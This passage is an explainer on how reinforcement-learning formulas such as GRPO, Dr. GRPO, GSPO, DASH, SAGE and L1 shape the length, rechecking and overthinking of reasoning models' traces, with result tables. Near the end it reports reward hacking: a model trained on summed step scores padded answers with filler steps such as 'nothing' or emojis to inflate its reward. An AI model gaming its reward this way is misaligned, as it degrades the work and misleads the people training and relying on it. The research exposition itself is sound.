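Among responses to the same problem, successful ones also repeated their final answer more often than unsuccessful ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplifies this small initial difference, so the model repeats its answers more and more. But the difference may arise because a response that finds its answer early has more room to repeat it and may also be more likely to be right. On average, training should not increase repetition that accompanies success without contributing to it, as in the 70–30 example.

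Their remedy, Dynamic Rollout Editing, changes the responses themselves ("rollout" is another word for a sampled response). It starts with four responses to a problem and tries to make a shorter version of each:

1. The software finds the sentence where the right answer first appears, adds "Final Answer" and lets the model finish.
2. If the model does not close its reasoning with the same answer, the software tries again one sentence later.
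3. Once it has a workable stopping point, it deletes the rest of the original trace and has the model write a new reply.
4. It keeps the edited version if the reply is right. Otherwise it uses an unedited copy.

All eight versions then go into one GRPO group. A successful edit scores 1, any other right response scores 0, and a wrong response scores −1. Suppose three of the four original responses are right and produce successful edits, while both versions of the fourth are wrong. The three edits score 1 and get an advantage of about +1.12, the three right originals score 0 and get about −0.16, and the two wrong responses score −1 and get about −1.44.

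The method now slightly penalises a correct but long-winded response. This penalty would also apply to the useful reasoning that the response shares with its edited version, so the method leaves the shared part of the original response out of the update. When Wei and colleagues removed this safeguard and let the penalty apply to the whole response, the model cut back its reasoning before the answer and later became less accurate.

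They used the method to train three Qwen3 models that could already reason, using mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on three years of AIME problems, graduate-level science questions and programming tasks. The figures in brackets are reasoning tokens as a share of the original model's.

| Model | Original | Plain GRPO | GRPO with a length penalty | Dynamic Rollout Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
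| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.8% | 71.5% (96%) | 70.5% (98%) | 72.3% (72%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.6% | 63.2% (98%) | 62.6% (96%) | 63.9% (78%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 80.8% | 78.7% (91%) | 79.1% (94%) | 79.8% (75%) |

Editing removed 22% to 28% of the reasoning, mostly text that came after the answer, and accuracy stayed within a point of the original. A general length penalty shortened the reasoning far less. The comparison is not quite even, because Wei and colleagues trained with editing until the traces met a length target, whereas the plain GRPO and length-penalty runs lasted 100 steps. It is still good evidence that much of the text after the answer was unnecessary.

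It is weaker evidence for the credit effect in particular. The method also penalizes continuing, because it scores a shorter right response above a longer one, so the two effects are hard to separate. Plain GRPO also slightly shortened all three models' traces. An outcome reward may add checking to a base model, as in the first run, without adding more to a model that already checks a lot.

Some overthinking also happens before the model reaches the answer. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) reports that, on graph problems, reasoning models seldom continue for long after reaching the right answer. Cutting off the end of the trace would save little on these problems.

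### Separate credit for each part of a trace

Sometimes checking keeps a model from giving an answer. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIME problem on which a small Nemotron model repeatedly worked out the right answer, 279. It then wrote, "Maybe the answer is 279, but I need to verify," and continued until it ran out of tokens without giving a final answer. GRPO would assign a negative advantage to this entire response, including the reasoning that found 279.

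To see what distinguishes wrong traces from right ones, Lee and colleagues sorted 960 traces from the Nemotron model into five bands by length and counted six signs of overthinking or self-doubt: repeated text, hedging, abandoned approaches, contradictions, recomputed numbers and unusual length. Recomputation separated the two groups most clearly. In every band except the longest, wrong traces recomputed numbers at 1.5 to 3 times the rate of right ones. In the shortest band, the rate was 14.6 per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 in right ones. Hedging words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared at about the same rate in both groups, 0.5 per 100 words.

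Sorting by length does not control for difficulty, so hard problems may cause both the recomputation and the errors. The count is also crude, since it flags any number that appears at least three times near arithmetic symbols. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that GRPO directly rewards recomputation, because if wrong responses to the same problem contain more recomputation, the outcome reward should discourage it. Wei and colleagues' seemingly opposite result concerns repetition of the final answer, which is a different behavior.

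Lee and colleagues' training method, DASH, divides a trace at each point where the model commits to an answer. A stretch that leads to a right answer gets positive credit and one that leads to a wrong answer gets negative credit, even within the same response. After the first answer, the advantage of a token is

+|A| × d, if the stretch ends in a right answer

−|A| × w, if it ends in a wrong answer

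Here |A| is the size of the response's ordinary GRPO advantage. The weight d shrinks each time the model reconfirms the same right answer, down to a fixed minimum. The weight w can grow from 1 to 3 over a wrong stretch. Suppose a response gives the right answer at token 400 and replaces it with a wrong one at token 1,000. GRPO would penalize all 1,000 tokens. DASH slightly reinforces the first 400 and concentrates the penalty on the last 600. The reward itself also gives such a response partial credit, which is larger the sooner the response ends after abandoning the right answer.

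The table shows the Nemotron model's accuracy across four mathematics tests and separately on one of them, the 2025 AIME. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Training | Average of four tests | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with a bonus for brevity | 56.9% | 45.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.5% | 47.2% |
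| Dr. GRPO | 58.1% | 50.3% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.5% | 47.5% |

The gains are modest, and Dr. GRPO did better without DASH on the 2025 AIME. Two other models gained more over plain GRPO, with OLMo-3 improving by 1.5 points and Phi-4 by 4.1.

Compared with Dr. GRPO alone, DASH reduced abandoned approaches by 41% and hedging by 14%, but responses stayed almost exactly as long. The DASH-trained model also pointed out contradictions 13% more often, which Lee and colleagues interpret as useful error detection. In one geometry problem, the model trained with plain GRPO tried eight sets of values without noticing that it had misunderstood how two circles touched. The DASH-trained model wrote "That can't be", found the misunderstanding and solved the problem in a response a little over half as long.

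DASH's shrinking credit for repeated right answers, the part aimed most directly at needless confirmation, contributed little to accuracy. Removing it lowered the average by 0.7 points, while removing the partial credit for traces that found and then lost the answer lowered it by 2.9. This makes sense because confirming a right answer again seldom changes the score, so discouraging it does little for accuracy.

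### Does reinforcement learning create the habit?

Many base models already check their work before they receive any reward, so reward cannot have started the habit in those models. Self-checking looked like a discovery of reinforcement learning because DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in the training of R1-Zero, when the model began to stop and reconsider its earlier work.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) compared two base models of similar size on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After identical training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either. Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that already appears in successful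 responses.

They tested this by giving Llama a few examples of such behaviour before reinforcement learning, and it then improved as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong solutions worked equally well if they showed the same habits, so Llama was not simply learning how to solve the puzzles. Examples padded with meaningless text to the same length did not help. When the examples showed four habits together, training strengthened only two of them, verification and backtracking, and weakened the other two, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

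Later in training, Qwen often stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another until it reached the target. An outcome reward can thus make explicit checking rarer when a model finds another way to succeed.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 cases, developers or researchers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18 cases. Other phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it. The table compares some of these runs with models that already used the word.

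| Model and training stage | MATH-500 accuracy, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, reinforcement learning | 10.8%, 91.4% | 0, under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning | 16.9%, 76.0% | under 0.01, 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training on text that included reasoning traces | 0.1%, 35.7% | 0.04, 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning from the base model | 52.3%, 84.9% | 5.07, 12.68 |
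| MiMo-7B, reinforcement learning from the base model | 65.8%, 76.4% | 4.95, 6.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reinforcement learning after a few examples with "wait" | 41.0%, 77.6% | 7.52, 0 |

OLMo-3 began using "wait" when its developers added reasoning traces to its training text, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled the word's frequency. But a different training recipe, shown in the last row of the table, eliminated it. Many responses in that run had hit the length limit, which might have discouraged extra words, so Kou and colleagues repeated the run with a much higher limit, and "wait" still disappeared. They also applied their recipe to the OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps, and the word became slightly rarer.

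The objection is right about where the habit usually comes from, but it doesn't explain the growth. An outcome reward can multiply or remove inherited checking, depending on the training recipe and perhaps on how well the checks work. The evidence is limited because Kou and colleagues counted words, and a model can check its work without writing "wait". All the runs also used mathematics problems and models of at most 32 billion parameters.

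Using an AI judge to count revisions is not necessarily more reliable. Based on human experts' labels for 60 sentences from OLMo-3, the estimated rate of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over the course of reinforcement learning. One AI judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, though another judge's results were close to the experts'.

In a further experiment, Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an inserted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the model was better at detecting errors but also raised more false alarms. "Wait" followed 73.7% of the solutions with an error, up from 47.1%, and 25.4% of those without one, up from 19.9%.

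That is what one would expect if a model loses a point for missing an error but not for raising a false alarm. Suppose 5% of a model's partial solutions contain an error. At the later rates, the model would write "wait" after an error in about 3.7% of all partial solutions and without an error in 24.1%. About 87% of the alarms would be false, even though "wait" had become a better indicator of errors than before.

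## How length enters the reward

In the earlier example of a model that rechecked right answers 70% of the time, the pushes towards and away from rechecking cancelled out. That calculation left out the original GRPO formula's division by response length, which can make responses longer or shorter even when the reward depends only on the answer. Many developers also add a length term to the reward, usually to shorten the trace.

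### The division by response length

Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, GRPO adjusts the model to maximise

(1/G) × Σ_i (1/|o_i|) × Σ_t min(ρ_i,t × A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i)

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in response i. The ratio ρ_i,t is the updated model's probability for token t divided by its probability when the response was sampled. The clip removes any further gain once the ratio has moved more than ε in the desired direction.

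At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so each token has a weight of A_i / |o_i|, ignoring the constant 1/G. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 1/500 = 0.002 in a 500-token response and 1/2,000 = 0.0005 in a 2,000-token response.

This affects the decision to continue. Suppose an attempt has gone wrong, and the model is equally likely to stop at 500 tokens or carry on to 2,000, with a wrong answer either way. The average push towards carrying on is

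0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.0005 + 0.002) = +0.000375

The extra 1,500 tokens achieve nothing, but training makes them likelier because they dilute the penalty.

For right answers the effect is reversed. In the 70–30 example, suppose a response takes 500 tokens if the model stops and 1,000 if it rechecks. At an advantage of +1, the average push towards rechecking is

0.7 × 0.3 × (0.001 − 0.002) = −0.00021

Dividing by length makes models recheck right answers less often and do more fruitless work on wrong ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified both effects.

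The two effects stay separate only if the model's text already differs between attempts that are going well and those that are going badly. Otherwise, both effects would act on the same decision and cancel, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. In practice, a failing attempt often contains signs of trouble, such as two results that disagree.

Hard problems lengthen responses because more attempts fail. Suppose an update makes failing attempts 10% longer and successful ones 10% shorter, and all start at the same length. If six of eight attempts fail, the average length rises by 5%. If only two fail, it falls by 5%. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which low accuracy lengthens responses and high accuracy shortens them. The paper adds that the effect on GRPO is modest, since right and wrong responses contribute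 about equally to each update. A problem the model never solves has no effect, because every advantage in its group is zero.

### Dr. GRPO

Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), a correction by Liu, Chen and colleagues, divides by a constant, such as the maximum length allowed, instead of by each response's own length. Stopping and continuing then receive the same penalty per token, so the average push in the failing example returns to zero.

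Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to groups in which most responses are right or most are wrong. With one right response out of eight, the absolute values of GRPO's advantages add up to 5.3, which is 66% of the total of 8 for an evenly split group. Without the division, the total is 1.75, which is 44% of the evenly split group's 4. The extra weight goes to very easy problems as well as very hard ones, so it does not by itself favour longer responses.

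To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each algorithm, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Responses grew longer under both algorithms as the score rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the score began to level off, but Dr. GRPO limited this later growth. On five test sets, wrong responses were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

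The later growth under GRPO was therefore largely wasted. But the early growth occurred under both algorithms, so the division by length cannot explain all of the growth. Some of the added reasoning may have helped the model solve problems, and an outcome reward would encourage that under any formula.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses lengthened throughout training. This growth is usually linked to self-reflection, as in DeepSeek's own account, but Liu and colleagues argue that part of it may come from the bias in GRPO's formula. They also found that R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than its base model, though responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The bias also appears in implementations of PPO, an older algorithm. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues examined did.

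Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, attribute the growth in response length to the combination of sharing credit equally among tokens and dividing by length. They regard length penalties as treating a symptom. The division looks more important, since Dr. GRPO also shares credit equally but, without the division, avoids most of the late growth. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) offers some evidence that accuracy depends little on the bias. It found the same accuracy trends when it repeated its comparison of training on right and wrong responses using the corrected formula.

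Dr. GRPO has since become a standard fix. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends it when responses keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve. Dr. GRPO removes an accidental reward for length without adding a penalty, so it does not discourage corrections that lead to a right answer. The same change also removes GRPO's slight pressure against rechecking right answers.

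### When training shortens responses

Other training runs have made responses shorter. Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO, is a successor to GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole response. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which reads images as well as text, with each algorithm separately and kept everything else the same. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

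GSPO also divides by response length, so the difference needs another explanation. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute it to clipping. GRPO clips individual tokens, while GSPO clips entire responses, which removes many more tokens from each update. In their runs, clipping also began at a smaller change in the ratio for wrong responses (0.002) than for right ones (0.0025). This removed more wrong responses, so right responses dominated the update, and dividing by length favours shorter right responses.

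LUSPO multiplies each response's contribution by its length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. Responses then grew longer, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME was up to 2.9% higher than with GSPO for one text model and 6.9% higher for another. The AIME is a small test, but the result suggests that GSPO's shorter traces left out some useful reasoning.

The choice of training questions can reverse the trend. When the researchers trained the image model with GSPO only on ViRL39K, a set of questions about charts, diagrams and science, its responses became shorter. When they added mathematics problems that need more complex reasoning, its responses grew longer. If longer responses are more often right, an outcome reward encourages longer responses regardless of the formula.

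If a model can do well without reasoning, its reasoning trace may almost disappear during training. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. When they rewarded only the right answer and the required format, GRPO cut the average response to almost nothing over 400 steps. Accuracy on MMAU, one of their three tests, still rose from 65.2% to 75.2%.

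One of the resulting errors shows how a very short trace can miss the context of a remark. In the recording, an uncle impersonates Superman, his nephew corrects him, and the uncle thanks him and mentions how much he has been practising. When asked why the uncle says this, the model picked the option about imitating Superman and gave a one-line reason. The right answer was that the uncle had mistaken the correction for praise, and finding it requires following the whole exchange.

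A model that already writes long traces may also write less after further training. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to four such models, and all four became more concise. Qwen3-8B's average response on the 2025 AIME fell from 18,342 tokens to 13,981 with GRPO and 14,082 with GSPO, so the choice of algorithm made little difference there. Wei and colleagues saw a smaller reduction in their plain GRPO runs.

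Liu, Chen and colleagues started from base models, which had more to gain from longer reasoning. By the arithmetic above, a model that already solves most of its training problems should instead learn to write shorter responses, and a cap on response length could shorten them further. Whether GRPO's formula lengthens or shortens responses therefore depends on the starting model, the problems and how often the model solves them.

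### A flat price per token

The simplest deliberate remedy subtracts the same amount for every token. Yu and colleagues needed one because they also tried rewarding the quality of the trace, with a judge model checking it against a list of criteria. Longer traces met more criteria, and without a penalty their length grew out of control. The researchers therefore added the term

0.15 × (1 − trace length / 256)

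Each extra token lowers the reward by 0.15/256, or about 0.0006, so a 100-token recheck lowers it by 0.059. A right answer adds 0.9 to the reward. If the recheck satisfies no further criteria, it increases the expected reward only when it raises the chance of a right answer by at least 6.5 percentage points.

The penalty therefore removes the checks with the least expected value. Suppose, as before, that a recheck fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 0.5% of right ones. If the first answer has a 95% chance of being right, rechecking adds about one point of accuracy, which is too little to offset the length penalty. At a 50% chance, it adds almost 15 points, which outweighs the penalty. The model also loses some useful corrections, since 1.5% of the checks it skips on the easier problems would have fixed an error.

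A model that cannot tell easy problems from hard ones, and is given both equally often, gains 7.9 points on average by rechecking every time. That gain is still larger than the length penalty, so the model keeps making useless checks on easy problems. A penalty high enough to remove those checks would also remove the valuable ones on hard problems.

A flat length penalty also applies to wrong responses. If every response in a group is wrong and length is the only other thing scored, the shortest gets the highest advantage. Training then rewards the model for giving up quickly on problems where more work might have helped.

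Yu and colleagues tried several weights for the penalty. On MMAR, a test that mixes speech, music and other sounds, accuracy was 64.6% with no penalty, 63.7% with a weight of 0.05, 66.1% with 0.10, 65.8% with 0.15 and 64.4% with 0.20. They conclude that a moderate penalty controls overthinking and a larger one shortens the trace too much. The pattern is plausible, but accuracy was lower with the smallest penalty than with none, so differences of about a point may be chance.

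### Lengths compared within a group

The right penalty per token varies with the problem, since 1,000 tokens is a lot for 17 + 26 and very little for an olympiad problem. A developer can instead compare each response's length with the others in its group. A simple version lowers the reward for correct responses that are longer than the group's average. A long response to a hard problem then isn't penalized if the others are, on average, at least as long.

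The length penalty can still discourage useful corrections, especially on easy problems. Suppose all four responses are right, but one contains a mistake that the model notices and fixes. The correction makes that response longer, so it scores 0.8 while the others score 1. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the corrected response gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a wrong answer would have received in its place.

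On a harder problem, a corrected response can still get a positive advantage. If the scores are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, the corrected response gets +0.24 and the wrong one gets −1.70. The corrected response in the first group gets a large negative advantage because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and a flat penalty would have the same effect. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, would give that response −0.15, and would give a wrong response in its place −0.75.

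A relative penalty also continues to apply however concise the responses become, because some will still be longer than average. Training can therefore keep shortening responses after it has removed the waste.

Even so, a relative length reward can accompany higher accuracy. *RPO* (2026), which trains on only part of each reasoning path, adds a reward that compares lengths within the group. Over three repeated runs, it had higher average accuracy than plain GRPO and DAPO, another GRPO variant, on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Without the length reward, the method sometimes lost accuracy. All runs were limited to 4,096 tokens, so part of the gain may have come from more responses finishing before the cut-off.

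### A penalty near the limit

DAPO includes a penalty only for responses that come close to the maximum length. Liu, Yin and colleagues used a version of it in all their runs:

min(0, 0.3 × ((L_max − L_buffer) − length) / L_buffer)

For the text models, L_max was 32,768 tokens and L_buffer was 4,096. A response could therefore use up to 28,672 tokens without a length penalty. After that the penalty rose steadily, to 0.15 at 30,720 tokens and 0.3 at the limit.

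Like the limit itself, this penalty discourages endless checking but not a few needless rechecks of a short problem. Useful corrections usually still raise the reward, because a late one loses at most 0.3 points, while turning a wrong answer into a right one gains a full point.

### A target length in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the desired length in the prompt, with an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens." In the first version, L1-Exact, the reward is

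(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − actual length|

A right answer that misses the target length by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7. The penalty is the same whether the answer is too long or too short, so it can also reward padding. If the target is 3,600 tokens and the model solves the problem in 400, it scores only 0.04. It would score higher if it filled the remaining 3,200 tokens with checks, useful or not.

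The second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum. A right answer scores

0.5 + α × (maximum − actual length)

with the result kept between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer scores 0. If α is again 0.0003, a right answer exactly on budget scores 0.5, one that is 500 tokens under scores 0.65, and one that is 1,000 tokens over scores 0.2. The model thus gains nothing from a short wrong answer. Savings also stop paying once the response is about 1,670 tokens under budget, where the score reaches 1.

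Both versions started from DeepScaleR, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems, but 20% to 40% off on other kinds of question. L1-Exact was about one point less accurate than a comparison model trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length targets. L1-Max matched the comparison model's accuracy, often using as few as half the tokens L1-Exact used.

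Short budgets remove a disproportionate amount of checking. Relative to length, words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as common in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones. Accuracy also rose steadily with the budget, so some of the work that short budgets removed was useful. Aggarwal and Welleck did not test how much of this gain came from the extra checks rather than from more room to solve the problem.

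L1-Max did fairly well even with little room for checking. It averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests using about 720 tokens per response, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size averaged 41.0% using about 750. Other developers have adopted the approach. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact length target and then about 100 with the maximum length, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

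### Learning from the model's own shorter traces

Huang and colleagues shorten traces without scoring length. On MATH-500, they found that more than half of the correct responses from three reasoning models continued after the answer first appeared. In one case, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. Their method, SAGE, searches for shorter traces that the model can already produce but that ordinary sampling often misses.

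Ordinary sampling commits to one token at a time. SAGE works with whole reasoning steps and follows several possible traces at once:

1. The model writes several possible next steps for each unfinished trace.
2. The software calculates the average log-probability per token of each extended trace and keeps the highest-scoring ones.
3. When a surviving trace contains the marker that ends the reasoning, the software stops it there and has the model answer.

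An earlier version of the search, which worked token by token, shows why the average matters. On 100 MATH-500 problems, ordinary sampling from a 7-billion-parameter model was right 84% of the time and used 3,419 tokens. The search reached 92% with 2,609 tokens. Ranking traces by the probability of only the latest token reduced accuracy to 79%, because the search often stopped too soon.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the model's probabilities helped to find short, correct traces. The researchers conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop. That is less certain, because the search also compares several candidates, which can improve accuracy even if the model has no reliable sign that it has finished. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that long traces are necessary, since the same model assigned high probability to shorter ones that worked.

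To make the improvement permanent, the researchers used SAGE during reinforcement learning. Two of the eight responses in each group came from SAGE and six from ordinary sampling, and the outcome reward stayed the same. The SAGE responses tended to be shorter and were more often correct, so training reinforced them. After training, the model no longer needed the search.

The table gives accuracy and average response length. The two DeepSeek models are small Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

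| Model and test | Original | After GRPO | After GRPO with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH-500 | 83.2%, 4,882 tokens | 83.6%, 3,907 | 84.8%, 2,915 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 20.9%, 11,669 | 24.1%, 8,263 | 26.5%, 7,479 |
| DeepScaleR, MATH-500 | 86.0%, 3,805 | 87.6%, 3,482 | 88.8%, 3,117 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 | 25.4%, 9,310 | 27.4%, 8,185 | 27.2%, 7,704 |
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 | 91.6%, 3,871 | 92.0%, 3,219 | 93.0%, 2,141 |
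| DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2025 | 37.1%, 12,540 | 38.4%, 10,123 | 38.0%, 6,583 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 94.4%, 5,640 | 93.6%, 4,470 | 95.0%, 3,015 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 | 66.6%, 13,981 | 66.6%, 10,052 |

SAGE shortened every model's responses further than GRPO alone, with higher or nearly the same accuracy. The runs differed only in the source of two responses, so other training differences don't confound the comparison. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that, on average, scores rose 2.1% and token use fell 44.1%. On the 2025 AIME, a run that combined SAGE with GSPO halved Qwen3-8B's response length to 9,183 tokens, while accuracy fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.0%. The article describes this result as having no loss of accuracy.

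Accuracy depends more on which text a method removes than on how much it removes. LC-R1, another method for compressing traces, cut the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 responses to 2,076 tokens, almost the same length as SAGE did. The model's accuracy fell to 87.3% with LC-R1 but rose to 93.0% with SAGE, so at least some of the text LC-R1 removed must have been useful.

SAGE discourages corrections less because its reward doesn't penalize them. A response that makes a mistake and fixes it scores the same as one that is right the first time. After training, the models more often stopped as soon as they reached the right answer, so much of the reduction in length came from cutting text that could no longer improve the answer.

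## What changes when the reasoning steps are scored

A length penalty lowers the reward by the same amount for every token, whether the token is part of a needed correction or a needless recheck. Process supervision scores each step separately, so in principle it could reward the correction and not the recheck. But most step scorers judge whether a step is correct, and a needless recheck usually is correct. If a model has worked out that 17 + 26 is 43 and then writes "43 − 26 is 17", the second step should get a full score. Whether training then produces more such steps depends mainly on how it combines the step scores.

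### How a step gets its score

To split a trace into steps, software needs a marker it can detect, such as a blank line, the end of a sentence or a heading. The model can learn to write fewer of these markers. *ExpRL* (2026) splits responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct at the headings the model already used. After training with process rewards and a length penalty, the model wrote far fewer headings, and many responses had only one step or none. In a run without the length penalty, on another version of Qwen3-4B, the number of steps stayed much more varied.

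Scoring reasoning steps requires labels, which can come from people or from sampled continuations. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human evaluation becomes more costly as traces grow longer. Labels from continuations cost less, but they can be wrong.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a step can lead to a right answer without being right itself. Suppose a model writes that 17 + 26 is 33, then corrects the mistake in six of eight continuations. If a step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, this wrong step scores 0.75. The better a model is at correcting itself, the less these scores show whether a step is correct.

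Developers usually build the scorer by adapting a language model. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. They then trained the model to classify reasoning steps as right or wrong, using steps that people had labeled. They trained only the new layer for three passes through the data, then the whole model for one more.

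During reinforcement learning, each step's score goes to the step's last token and also counts towards the advantages of all earlier tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward for a whole trace as the sum of its step scores.

### From choosing answers to training models

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision on mathematical word problems. According to the summary in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), training on outcomes alone needed few labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while process supervision greatly reduced errors in the traces. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues released *Let's Verify Step by Step* along with PRM800K, the collection of human step labels that Cheng and colleagues used.

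Step scorers proved useful for choosing among finished answers. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs on competition problems, using 1,024 answers to each problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the answer with the best step scores 62.6%.

Training is a harder test for a scorer because the model learns to write whatever scores well, including text unlike anything used to build the scorer. DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in developing R1, and gave reward hacking as one reason for avoiding them. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments that split traces by sentence, line or tag, and scored the steps using an AI judge, fixed rules or the model's uncertainty. None of these designs gave a useful training signal at any of the three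 model sizes tested. A signal that seemed plausible for linear algebra was also quite different from one that suited logic.

Scorers have since improved. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Fan and colleagues report a score of 28.9 for a 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on sampled continuations and 56.5 for one the same size trained on human labels. Their own 4-billion-parameter scorer reached 85.2, although its training reward depended only on whether it judged the whole solution correctly. It writes a critique before giving its scores, and checking the steps helps it judge the solution correctly. But a scorer that finds errors more accurately would still give full marks to a step that correctly rechecks earlier work.

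### Sums, minimums and changes

Suppose a scorer gives every step 0.9. The total depends on the rule for combining the scores:

| Rule | Five steps | Ten steps | Effect of one more step at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 9.0 | Adds 0.9 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.35 | Reduces the total by a tenth |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |

Summing the step scores therefore rewards padding. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on competition mathematics. They added the step scores to a reward of 1 for a right answer. Responses grew longer, with more steps, and accuracy fell below that of a model trained with the answer reward alone.

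One problem asked for the tenth term of a sequence. The model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and later steps that contained only a word or an emoji. A step that read "nothing" still scored 0.13. The response earned 146.42 in total, so the one point for a right answer hardly mattered. These steps are filler rather than rechecks, but adding up the step scores rewards extra steps of either kind.

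Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a sound step and an unnecessary recheck both earn 0, while a step that scores 0.3 earns −0.5. Adding a correct recheck therefore increases the reward only if it fixes the answer. Delta uses the difference between neighbouring scores, so most terms cancel and the total cannot keep growing. Both remedies made training more stable.

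Cheng and colleagues use the minimum of the step scores instead of their sum. People who choose among finished responses often rank them by their worst step, and the researchers argue that training should follow the same rule. In their example, a response has three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of which are wrong. Summing the scores made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely. Over many updates, the model learned to plan without solving the problem. Using the minimum made every step of the response less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step.

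To get this effect without rewriting the training software, they give low scores nearly all the weight:

new score_i = score_i × e^(−score_i / T) / Σ_j e^(−score_j / T)

With T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 are converted to new scores that add up to about 0.20, close to the minimum. In the experiments, training with the plain sum collapsed almost at once. Training with the minimum matched the results of training on checked answers in 30% of the training steps. The best model also used checked answers for a tenth of the problems.

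Using the minimum step score gives the model no credit for correcting a mistake. If an error scores 0.2 and the model then fixes it with a step that scores 0.9, the minimum is still 0.2, the same as if the model had left the error alone. Rechecks earn nothing whether or not they fix an error, so the incentive to correct mistakes has to come from the reward for the answer. Cheng and colleagues also saw models shrink their responses to one step or none. In one case, they traced this to how they had calculated the average used for comparison.

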